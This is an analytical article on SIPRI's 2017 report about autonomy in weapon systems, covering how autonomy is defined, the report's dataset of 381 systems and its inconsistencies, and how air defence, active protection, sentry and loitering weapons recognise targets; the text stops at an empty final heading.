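# SIPRI's 2017 report Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems

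## The report and its view of autonomy as a property of functions

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, examines how far military machines already carried out tasks without human input and what was speeding or slowing that development. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, released it in November 2017, the same week that a new United Nations body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, first met in Geneva.

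The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. States had been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the treaty since 2013, and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before agreeing to set up the GGE. By October 2017, 19 states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using LAWS. Most other states said they were not ready to discuss a ban because they were still working out what more autonomy in weapons would mean.

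SIPRI began its project in February 2016 to give these states a "reality check", as Boulanin put it in *A Primer on Autonomy* (2016). The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for it, though Boulanin and Verbruggen state that the views are theirs alone. Boulanin, a political scientist, led the work, and Verbruggen joined as a research assistant that April. SIPRI planned four working papers and a final report in early 2017. The primer came out in December 2016 with Boulanin's *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016). The final report followed eleven months later. It covers the technology that autonomy rests on, how much autonomy existing weapons have, what drives and hinders its development, and where the relevant innovation happens. It draws on published literature, interviews with experts, a survey of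 military research projects in eleven countries, and a dataset of 381 military systems.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Any such survey depends on what counts as autonomy, and in 2017 there was no agreement on that. Boulanin and Verbruggen adapt a working definition from the defence analyst Andrew Williams, describing autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with the environment. They acknowledge that engineers, roboticists and computer scientists use the word differently, and sort these uses under three headings borrowed from Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy of 2012. In a 2014 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Scharre had complained that "autonomous robot" could bring to mind anything from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to the Terminator.

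Under one heading, autonomy describes the command relationship between human and machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine needs human input at some stage; for a weapon, a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", no one can intervene. Human Rights Watch had used the same terms for weapons in 2012. Some machines move between these settings, an arrangement engineers call "sliding autonomy". Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, think that many official definitions confuse a machine's ability to do a task alone with the control people keep over it. The ability is a technical fact, but the degree of control is largely a choice, so a machine fully able to do a task alone may still work under human control.

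A second usage, more common among engineers, concerns how sophisticated the machine's decisions are. An automatic machine, such as a factory arm, follows a fixed procedure and cannot respond to unexpected events. Automated and autonomous machines both can, but experts disagree about how to distinguish them. According to Williams, an automated system follows set rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands what its commander wants and chooses how to act, and its individual actions may be unpredictable. Boulanin and Verbruggen find the distinction useful in theory but very hard to apply to real machines.

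The third approach, used in Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems, is to identify which tasks the machine performs by itself. The report groups these tasks into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with people) and health management (such as refuelling or detecting faults). This functional approach does not replace the other two, because one can still ask, for each task, who is in command and how sophisticated the software is.

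### Sense, decide, act

To do any task alone, a physical machine must be able to sense, decide and act. Sensors gather data and software interprets them. To detect targets, the software usually looks for predefined patterns and compares them with stored examples. The control system decides what to do, and motors and hydraulic cylinders drive the parts that carry it out, such as wheels, wings or weapons.

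Machines differ most in how they decide. Boulanin and Verbruggen follow Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence in dividing control systems into reactive and deliberative ones. The simplest reactive system consists of if-then rules. Their example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. Such a system works only where its sensors can observe everything relevant to the decision. A better reactive system also has a model of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's map of the floor, but fixed rules still determine what it does in each situation.

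A deliberative system adds a goal and a way of scoring outcomes against it. If the goal is to pick up an object, success might score 1, failure 0, and picking it up and then dropping it 0.5. The system searches possible actions, estimates their consequences and takes the action that best serves the goal. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, works this way when it computes the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. Deliberation lets a machine handle situations its designers did not foresee, although it still does only what its program allows.

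The mine and the Meteor missile show that a more sophisticated weapon is not always more independent of people. The Meteor has far more machine intelligence and works out its own route, but its target is settled in advance. Humans have less say over who gets hit by the mine, which follows a single rule and whose victim nobody chooses.

### The argument for judging functions

Boulanin and Verbruggen's case for the functional approach rests partly on the observation that human control varies between the functions of a single weapon. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, is an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and dives into it. It can navigate to its search area autonomously while its attack stays under the control of an operator, who can call it off until seconds before impact.

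Technical sophistication also varies by function. Fairly simple software can steer an aircraft, because the air has few obstacles and its physics is well understood. Recognising a vehicle against a cluttered background is much harder, and the target-recognition software of 2017 made many more false detections in crowded scenes or bad weather.

Control can also change during a mission or between missions. The Harop has another mode in which it attacks without human approval. The choice of mode depends on the task, the surroundings and the rules the force works under. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary, notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy.

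The last premise is that people's objections depend on which function is autonomous. An aircraft that finds its own targets raises many ethical, legal and strategic worries, few of which apply to one that only finds its own way home.

Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that calling a whole weapon autonomous is "imprecise, if not meaningless", and that diplomats should discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS. They argue that the LAWS label had kept delegates disputing the level at which a system becomes autonomous.

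The premises support "imprecise" better than "meaningless". They show that one can learn very little about a weapon from its overall level of autonomy, but the category can still be defined. One can pick out the functions that matter and call a weapon autonomous when it performs them without a human, which is more or less what the Red Cross does.

### Two weapons under three definitions

Whether a real weapon counts as autonomous depends heavily on the wording of the definition, as three of those collected by Boulanin and Verbruggen show. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, a weapon is autonomous if no "human operator" has to step in after its activation for it to "select and engage targets". The British definition, from a doctrine publication of August 2017, requires a system that can understand higher-level "intent and direction" and decide on a course of action from that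 understanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires autonomy in the "critical functions", meaning that the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It defines "select" as searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking.

A landmine follows an if-then rule. A radar-seeking loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy flies to a preset area, searches for radar signals that match a stored type and dives into their source.

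Neither is autonomous by the British standard, since neither understands anything about a commander's intent. Hardly any machine would meet that standard. Taddeo and Blanchard call the threshold atypically high, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* interprets it as close to general artificial intelligence.

The American definition clearly covers the Harpy, which finds and attacks targets by itself once someone launches it. A mine also goes off without further intervention, but it is hard to say whether a pressure plate "selects" anything. The legal and ethical scholar Heather Roff had already complained that the American text leaves it unclear whether selecting includes detecting. The Pentagon does not have to settle this, because the directive that contains the definition exempts mines.

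Under the ICRC's wording the Harpy again qualifies, and the mine probably does too, because detection counts as selection and a pressure plate detects a footstep. The ICRC seems to recognise this difficulty, since its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats anti-personnel landmines separately, as a "specific case". Taddeo and Blanchard would exclude them altogether, because a mine pursues no goal and only responds to a trigger, which makes it automatic in their terms.

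All three positions have changed since 2017, but the changes don't settle these cases. The Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, the first major update since 2012 according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). The revision replaced "human operator" with "operator", a change that *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* examines. This makes no difference to two weapons that have no operator once they are active. A further update was pending in 2026. The ICRC has moved closer to the American phrasing, and now describes systems that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets" without further human intervention (ICRC, 2026).

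Britain's position has changed the most. It adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which is based on deciding and acting towards goals within set parameters, but Taddeo and Blanchard found that it did not withdraw its older, stricter definitions. By 2024 the Ministry of Defence was resisting any official definition, arguing that definitions can lead to legal instruments that restrict weapons. It is therefore unclear whether Britain considers the Harpy autonomous.

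Even the governments that funded the SIPRI study would probably have disagreed about whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. Switzerland's working definition covers any weapon that takes over, even partly, tasks governed by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The Dutch definition covers weapons that attack targets matching preset criteria and that no human can stop after launch. The Harpy seems to meet both definitions. In 2020, Germany reserved the term for weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use, which probably rules out the Harpy because people decide where to send it and what it may hit.

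Some of the disagreement over definitions is tactical. The UN's disarmament research institute had warned that states would pick definitions to suit their aims, and the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* records that the GGE's first meeting ended without an agreed definition. But the disagreement is also partly about language. In *Complications of a Common Language*, Ekelhof (2017) found that people interpret "autonomy", "target selection and attack" and "human intervention" differently, even though the widely accepted formula about selecting and attacking targets without human intervention looks clear. For example, whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends almost entirely on what "select" means.

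### Objections to the functional approach

A definition based on functions covers many old weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the formula used in some version by the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. Boulanin and Verbruggen accept this consequence. They expect most states and most civil society experts to find most of these weapons unproblematic, and they want delegates to ask why, and in what circumstances that would change. The ICRC has defended its own broad definition in much the same way. This answer suits researchers better than treaty drafters, because falling under a treaty's definition has legal consequences and a broad definition soon needs exceptions. Norway was already making one in 2017, when it set aside highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and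 time.

Supporters of a ban have a different reason to be wary of treating autonomy as a property of functions. A ban must specify what it prohibits, and "autonomy in weapon systems" only names a topic for discussion. Delegates could spend years separating navigation from targeting while the weapons come into use. That worry about time is fair, but narrow definitions of whole systems have hardly served the cause better. In *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, a report for campaigners from that year's CCW meeting, Acheson (2016) suspected delegations of wanting definitions so futuristic that they would not cover any weapon anyone planned to build. France told the same meeting that LAWS "do not currently exist". Britain could declare that it had no plans to acquire such weapons, but the campaign group Article 36 observed that this statement need not constrain it at all.

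A functional view of autonomy is also compatible with prohibition. The ICRC, which uses a functional definition, now calls for binding rules with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and Stop Killer Robots lists the SIPRI report as a resource on its website.

A more theoretical weakness is that the approach judges autonomy by function without establishing which functions matter. Boulanin and Verbruggen rely on the term "critical functions" for this, but SIPRI's own work has not used it consistently. In the 2016 primer, Boulanin applied it to battlefield intelligence as well as the use of force. The glossary of the 2017 report limits it to selecting and attacking targets. Bode and Huelss, who study how such weapons shape international norms, also concentrate on targeting and cite the SIPRI report when they list the steps of targeting. Yet Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that supposedly non-critical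 functions, such as navigation or swarming, can multiply a weapon's offensive power.

The best defence is that the law determines which functions matter. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, so the functions that matter are the ones that take over those judgements. The Swiss definition uses this criterion. This answer is reasonable, but it comes from law, and analysing functions alone would not have produced it.

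The most awkward objection comes from the report itself. Automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that lets a weapon find targets, checks whether a signature picked up by the sensors matches a stored template. It cannot learn new signatures once deployed. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as "closer to basic automation than autonomy". They go further in their glossary, where they reserve "autonomous system" for machines that can compose and choose between courses of action based on some understanding of the situation. By that definition, the Harpy would have autonomous targeting but would hardly be an autonomous system.

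This does no harm under the report's working definition, which depends only on whether a human performs the task. People who live near a radar station care whether someone checked the target, however sophisticated the software is. Crude software arguably makes things worse, because the automatic target recognition (ATR) of 2017 could not tell whether civilians surrounded its target. Still, the report uses one word in two senses, and readers have to keep track of which sense applies.

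Taddeo and Blanchard propose calling a machine autonomous if it can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention. This criterion can include a rule-based program but excludes landmines. They also want definitions to mention a machine's capacity to adapt its own rules, which they see as a main source of unpredictability and which the American and ICRC texts leave out. Koniar (2024) argues in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither the human–machine relationship nor the complexity of a machine's decisions has yet yielded a definition suitable for regulation.

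## The dataset and what its numbers mean

To judge autonomy function by function, Boulanin and Verbruggen listed machines and recorded what each one could do by itself. The list included 381 systems as of April 2017. That total is easy to misread because fewer than half of the systems carry weapons, and by SIPRI's count only 49 can attack a target without a person approving the attack.

### How SIPRI built the dataset

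The dataset covers systems in use or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. SIPRI took the first eleven from its ranking of the 100 largest arms companies in 2014. The ranking omits Chinese companies for lack of sales data, but SIPRI believed that at least nine of China's ten main state-owned arms conglomerates would have made the list.

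The report does not keep strictly to these twelve countries. Its appendix includes the Skyguard, a Swiss system used by 35 countries, more than any other air defence system listed there.

A system qualified for the dataset if it performed at least one function autonomously in any of the report's five areas. It also had to be unmanned, although devices that defend crewed ships and tanks counted. For each system, the researchers recorded its type, purpose, makers, users and stage of development. They relied on open sources, such as industry guides, company websites, press releases, newspapers, scientific articles and YouTube videos, and on some interviews.

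The researchers aimed for at least three independent sources per system. This was difficult for many systems because details were scarce, sources might be biased or translations were uncertain. They therefore colour-coded each entry by reliability. The printed appendix uses asterisks instead: one for conflicting information, two for a lack of sources, and none for information they considered reasonably trustworthy.

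Relying on open sources also affects what gets counted. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected that they had missed many systems with autonomous health management, because news articles and sales brochures rarely mention it. Navigation is probably overcounted, because manufacturers like to advertise it. Most of the systems reported to have "autonomous navigation" only followed coordinates that a human had entered.

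### What SIPRI left out

The largest omission is guided munitions, such as cruise missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fused weapons, which SIPRI left out because mapping them would have required a separate study. It also ignored the autonomy of the missiles that air defence systems fire. Among active protection systems, which shield armoured vehicles from incoming rockets and missiles, it considered only those that physically strike the projectile, not those that jam it.

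To be included, loitering munitions had to be able to stay in the air for more than 30 minutes. This rule excluded the Switchblade, a well-known American model that can loiter for only ten. The appendix does include two cancelled American designs with a loitering time of 30 minutes, so SIPRI did not apply the rule exactly.

The line between munitions and weapon systems is also somewhat arbitrary. The Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack them without further approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it works very much like a loitering weapon, but they leave it out of the count, and this exclusion matters for their finding about offensive weapons. The appendix adds to the confusion by including a sample of guided munitions, going back to the German V-2 rocket of 1944, with the dataset listed as the source.

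### What the 381 systems can do

Of the 381 systems, 195 are unarmed, 175 are armed and 11 have an unclear status. Boulanin and Verbruggen included unarmed systems to give a broader picture and because someone could arm them later. Most of the systems (221) are aircraft, while 90 operate on the ground, 68 at sea and 2 in more than one domain.

Development was complete for 225 systems and under way for 131. Another 11 had been cancelled, and the development stage of 14 was unknown. The completed systems include some that armed forces retired or never bought, so 225 is not the number in service.

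The table shows how many systems had autonomous functions in each area. The counts add up to more than 381 because one system can have several.

| Function | Armed | Unarmed | Armed status unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 83 | 184 | 10 | 277 |
| Targeting | 130 | 23 | 1 | 154 |
| Intelligence | 11 | 42 | 3 | 56 |
| Interoperability | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Health management | 16 | 26 | 0 | 42 |

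The threshold for inclusion was low. Of the 336 systems that can move at all, 277 are counted under mobility, including robots that follow a soldier and aircraft that land themselves by fixed rules. The intelligence category includes the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone whose sensor can tell water from anything else. Under interoperability, every system that could work in a swarm was still a prototype or in development, and deployed systems did little more than pass data to one another.

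Boulanin and Verbruggen state that the dataset is not comprehensive, so readers cannot treat its proportions as shares of the world's arsenals. It also counts models rather than individual weapons, so the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun used by 22 countries, counts once, the same as a prototype that nobody has bought.

### How many can attack by themselves

Targeting is the area that matters most for the debate on autonomous weapons, but only some of the 154 systems with autonomous targeting can attack without approval. They divide as follows:

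- 50 are weapons that use target recognition as a decision aid. The software may find, track and select a target, but a human decides whether to attack.
- 31 are weapons that also use it as a decision aid, but SIPRI could not establish whether they can attack by themselves. Most are air defence systems.
- 49 are weapons that can attack without a human's direct involvement.
- 24 are not known to be armed. One is the MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance aircraft that finds and classifies targets for others.

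The first three groups make up the 130 armed systems in the table. The other 45 armed systems have no recorded autonomy in targeting. They might fly a route or return to base by themselves, while a person does all the aiming and firing.

A misplaced footnote makes the passage on the 49 harder to follow. It says that open sources could not show whether the weapons could fire without an operator's approval, which contradicts the sentence it is attached to. The note fits the 31 unclear cases and almost certainly belongs there.

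It is therefore wrong to call the dataset a list of "381 autonomous weapons." Of the 381 systems, 206 are unarmed or not known to be armed. The armed systems also differ in what they do autonomously, and include both drones that land themselves and missiles that pick their own targets.

Campaigners have come close to this misreading. In *Killer robots*, a briefing for the United Nations Association – UK, Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) wrote that SIPRI had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems developed for defence purposes". They added that 175 of these were in weapon systems and that most were remote-controlled drones, which makes the passage much fairer than the headline number alone. But "autonomous systems" is still the wrong description of machines that qualified through a single autonomous function, and Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted to avoid applying that label to whole systems.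 A reader who remembers only the number and the briefing's title will probably think that SIPRI counted 381 killer robots.

### Checking the 49

The appendix names the weapons with autonomous engagement, so readers can check the total. The four main tables list 19 air defence systems, 17 active protection systems, 3 robotic sentry weapons and 9 loitering munitions, or 48 in all.

The missing weapon is probably the Taranis, an experimental British combat aircraft. It is the only system with autonomous engagement in a separate table of unmanned combat systems. This is an inference, because Boulanin and Verbruggen do not explain how they reached 49 and describe that table as a non-representative sample. The Taranis is also an odd weapon to include, since it was still under development and Donaldson and colleagues describe it as being under a human operator's control "for now".

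The tables also give the number of countries using each system, and many of the 49 turn out to have no users.

| Type | Listed with autonomous engagement | With at least one user |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | 19 | 17 |
| Active protection systems | 17 | 12 |
| Robotic sentry weapons | 3 | 2 |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | 4 |
| Combat aircraft (Taranis) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 35 |

The 14 without users include five cancelled loitering munitions, a laser still in development and a retired sentry gun. The count of 35 with users may still be too high, because the main text lists only seven active protection systems as in use, while the appendix lists users for twelve. Using the main text's figure would reduce the total to 30.

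The sentry gun entries have a more serious problem, because they conflict with the main text. The appendix lists Samsung's SGR-A1, the Israeli Sentry Tech and the South Korean Super aEgis II as capable of autonomous engagement. According to the main text, the SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took control and decided whether to fire. Neither of those two entries has an asterisk, so SIPRI graded their information as reasonably trustworthy.

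Only the Super aEgis II clearly belongs on the list, since its manufacturer designed it to carry out the whole process alone. The company later added modes that require human approval or supervision because prospective buyers worried about mistakes. According to the manufacturer, all current users had chosen the mode that requires approval. The 49 therefore counts weapons by what they can do, not by how armed forces use them.

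If the main text is right about the other two guns, the total falls to 47. If the guns are counted and all 31 unclear systems can attack by themselves, it rises to 80. SIPRI's evidence supports a range of 47 to 80 better than an exact count of 49.

The report also contains smaller errors. The text names nine countries that produce active protection systems, but the table lists only seven, omitting South Africa and Sweden. The report gives the LD2000, a Chinese air defence system, a tracking range of 3,000 kilometres, six times that of the Arrow 2 missile defence system. The unit should presumably be metres.

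### The figure of 89 countries

The report's most striking number on the spread of these weapons, 89 countries, has a similar weakness because the report describes it in three different ways. In their chapter on existing weapons, Boulanin and Verbruggen state that at least 89 countries have "automatic" air defence systems. The title of the accompanying map refers to countries with "automatic" or "semi-automatic" systems. The concluding chapter gives 89 as the number of countries that have deployed or are developing systems that can find and attack targets autonomously.

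The report's main text and appendix cover different groups of air defence systems. The dataset has 56 with autonomous targeting functions, but the appendix lists only 19 that can attack without approval. The main text lists 11 automatic air defence systems for the United States and 8 for Russia, while the appendix has only 5 American systems, including joint projects, and 3 Russian ones. According to the text, the oldest automatic air defence system still in use is the S-75 Dvina, a Soviet missile system from 1957, but it is not among the 19 in the appendix.

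On SIPRI's evidence, the number of countries with air defences that can fire by themselves is probably below 89. It is at least 35, because that many countries use the Skyguard. The Phalanx and the Russian AK-630 have about 20 users each, so the total is probably well above 35. The appendix gives only the number of users for each system, and the exact total can't be worked out without knowing which countries they are.

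### The unpublished dataset

Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that the dataset would be on SIPRI's website in November 2017, the month the report came out, but SIPRI seems never to have put it there. SIPRI's web page for the report does not mention a dataset. In 2024, its databases page described collections on arms transfers, the arms industry and assistance with arms control, but apparently none on autonomy. A copy may still exist somewhere less visible.

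This makes the report much less useful as a source of statistics. Leaving aside the guided munitions, the appendix names 51 systems, and the text mentions some others as examples. Most of the remaining 330 are unnamed. Nobody outside SIPRI can see which 31 weapons it could not classify, check the sources behind an entry or update the counts as weapons change. Nor can they resolve the inconsistencies above, which would probably take an afternoon with the full dataset.

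### Other catalogues

Other researchers have compiled lists with different scopes, but none is a direct replacement for SIPRI's dataset. The closest in time is Heather Roff's survey of autonomous weapons, which Arizona State University released in September 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen refer readers to it for the autonomous capabilities of many guided munitions, so it covers part of what SIPRI left out.

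Two later catalogues each examine a single type of weapon. One of them, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), describes 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. It records each system's history, range, targets, variants and automated or autonomous features. Its figure of 60 is consistent with SIPRI's 89, because the catalogue covers half as many air defence systems and also gives a minimum, but such totals do depend on which systems a researcher includes.

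*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2023) covers a global sample of 24 loitering munitions. SIPRI's appendix lists nine, because it includes only those that can attack autonomously.

Both catalogues draw on much the same kinds of sources as SIPRI did, including manufacturers' brochures, government press releases and news reports. The 2023 catalogue also uses evidence posted on social media. Their main advantage is that they are public. Watts and Bode link to their references, mark gaps as "No Data Available" and invite readers to report errors, so outsiders can dispute individual entries. SIPRI's colour code for reliability was a good idea that the catalogues do not seem to share, but readers can make little use of such a grade when they cannot see the sources behind it.

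The catalogues also state the limits of open sources more plainly. Watts and Bode call their entries on loitering munitions indicative, not definite. They had not used the weapons or seen them tested, and they did not know the rules armed forces follow when operating them. A munition may have an autonomous feature that no army has ever switched on. The same limits apply to SIPRI's 49 systems.

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) instead describes ten weapons as examples to inform thinking, including a loitering munition called the Drone 40 and an unmanned boat. Ten chosen examples can illustrate autonomy in practice but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

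Each of these lists covers only what was known when it was compiled. Even the most recent, the catalogue of loitering munitions, relies on web sources last checked in January 2023, so it cannot show how many such weapons exist in 2026.

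## The weapons that find and attack targets themselves, in 2017 and now

Every weapon that could attack without approval in 2017 depended on automatic target recognition (ATR) software, so the software's limits largely determined what the weapon could do. Engineers invented ATR in the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it still worked on the same principle.

### How the software recognised targets

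ATR software matches its sensor data against simple stored signatures. It typically recognises a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. If several objects match, preset rules determine which one takes priority.

Boulanin and Verbruggen called these weapons' ability to recognise targets "rather rudimentary". Most automatic target recognition (ATR) software could recognise only large, well-defined military objects, and it was reliable only in good weather against a plain background. Only sentry guns used it on people, and it could detect a person but could not tell a civilian from a soldier.

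The software distinguished between military and civilian objects only crudely, by ignoring everything that didn't match its target type. A weapon set to attack tanks should ignore a school bus. But it would not take into account a school bus parked next to the tank it was attacking, and it could not tell whether the tank's crew had surrendered.

Better sensors would not have solved this. Developers needed many images of each target against different backgrounds and in different weather, and armed forces often kept such images secret. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples to tell objects apart, could have replaced much of the hand programming. But nobody could reliably predict how a trained system would react to something unlike its training data, and in 2017 automatic target recognition based on machine learning was still experimental.

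### Air defence systems

Air defence systems use radar to find incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships at close range, puts each object through three tests:

- Is it getting closer?
- Will it hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path?
- How fast is it moving?

The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship at a speed within limits the crew can adjust. These checks don't identify the object. To protect airliners, operators of air defences generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Larger missile defences often send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may still be harmless. Short-range guns seldom have this feature.

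A commander decides when to activate the system. An operator then either approves each launch or supervises and can abort. Boulanin and Verbruggen assumed that short-range guns normally fire under supervision, because they are the last line of defence. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has a fully automatic mode that the navy reserves for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

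Requiring human approval does not always prevent disaster. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew fired while under stress and already believing that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them.

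Boulanin and Verbruggen present this as a case of people trusting automation too little, but people can also trust it too much. Operators check a system less once it seems reliable, and their vigilance can fade after as little as 30 minutes of passive supervision. After two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003, the American general in charge described the problem as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

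The Vincennes case is a better argument for improving training and displays than for removing the crew. Aegis reported the aircraft's climb and signal correctly, but it might not have recognised an airliner and held fire by itself.

### Active protection systems

The crew of an armoured vehicle has no time to approve a shot at an incoming rocket. An active protection system detects the projectile by radar, infrared or ultraviolet, calculates its speed and path, and fires a small rocket or a blast of shot at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from within 10 metres.

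All 17 models in SIPRI's dataset therefore carry out the whole sequence by themselves, from finding a target to attacking it. The crew decides whether to turn the system on, and can override it or shut it down if something goes wrong. When mounted on an unmanned vehicle, Israel's Trophy system reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its operator.

Since the target is a projectile, the main danger is to bystanders. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, and concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States had not fielded any by 2017. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without causing civilian casualties.

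### Robotic sentry weapons

A sentry gun usually has more time, but its target is a person. South Korea's Super aEgis II uses ordinary and thermal cameras to recognise people by heat and movement, supposedly up to 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres by night. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and then fire, all without an operator.

DODAAM added an approval mode because prospective buyers asked for it, at a time when no treaty dealt specifically with such weapons. In this mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. This safeguard is easy to reverse because the gun still has a fully autonomous mode.

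### Loitering munitions

Israel developed the first of these weapons after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where attacks on enemy air defences had been important. By 2017 SIPRI knew of four operational models that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli.

| Munition | Year | Loitering time | Operator control of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1994 or earlier | 2 hours | None after launch |
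| Harop | 2005 | 6 hours | Optional |
| Harpy NG | 2016 | 9 hours | Optional |
| Orbiter 1K | 2016 | 3 hours | Optional |

In autonomous mode, the other three hunt for radars as the Harpy does. A munition that doesn't find its priority targets moves on to secondary ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought armed forces used this mode only for attacks on air defences. That would make sense technically, because an active radar emits a distinctive, easily matched signal.

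An operator usually stays in control when attacking targets such as armoured vehicles, watching through the munition's cameras. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

The United States, Britain and Germany also began developing loitering munitions with autonomous attack modes, including the American LOCAAS and NLOS-LS, the British BLADE and the German Taifun. They cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, but their main evidence is that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. That may explain why LOCAAS was cancelled, but it is weak evidence of why Britain and Germany cancelled their programmes.

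### Were loitering munitions the only offensive type?

Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that loitering munitions were the only "offensive" weapons known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. Their own description of the Dual-Mode Brimstone contradicts this. This British missile searches for armoured vehicles within an assigned area, and nobody approves its choice of target unless the operator guides it with a laser. Before launch, the operator judges whether civilians or friendly forces might be in the area. The missile uses radar and can reportedly reject cars, buses and buildings. Several missiles fired together can divide the targets among themselves.

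SIPRI left the Brimstone out of its count only because it excluded guided munitions. The main text describes the Brimstone as the only operational guided munition that selects its own targets, but the appendix lists Norway's Naval Strike Missile, which compares infrared images with a library of ship models, as complete and in use by three countries. The manufacturer says the chance of this missile mistakenly attacking a civilian ship is close to zero, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report no independent tests of that claim.

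*Where to draw the line* (2017), which the Dutch peace organisation PAX published the same month, used a broader category. It also included unmanned bombers and ground systems among weapons with automated critical functions, though the level of human control varied.

SIPRI's finding is therefore defensible for the operational weapons in its dataset, but wrong as a statement about all weapons in 2017. The report's executive summary doesn't limit the finding to those operational weapons.

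### What encouraged autonomy and what held it back

Speed was a major attraction of autonomy, because software can react to a missile or a cyberattack faster than any person. Autonomous weapons could also operate without tiring, work where an enemy jams radio links, and act in groups too large for people to steer individually. Autonomy might save money as well. By one estimate, keeping one surveillance drone on continuous patrol took 110 people, and a US Air Force study found that having one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more.

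Many officers distrusted unproven software, and some saw unmanned systems as a threat to their profession. In one survey, a third of US Air Force pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. The law was another obstacle to autonomy. An attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody has an objective measure of military advantage that a programmer could use. Public opposition, cost and slow procurement also held autonomy back.

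Testing was perhaps the hardest technical problem. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but proofs become unmanageable as programs grow. They can also run the program through sample situations, but samples always leave something out. The more a machine can sense and do, the more situations there are to check, until checking them all becomes impossible. If a weapon keeps learning after deployment, its program changes each time it learns, and engineers have to test it again. In 2017 they had no reliable method for doing so.

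Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore predicted that machine learning was unlikely to enter deployed weapons in the near future unless engineers solved some of these verification problems. They also knew that armed forces sometimes deploy weapons that haven't passed their tests. The US Air Force had deployed the Predator drone even though it failed its operational evaluation.

### Target recognition in Ukraine

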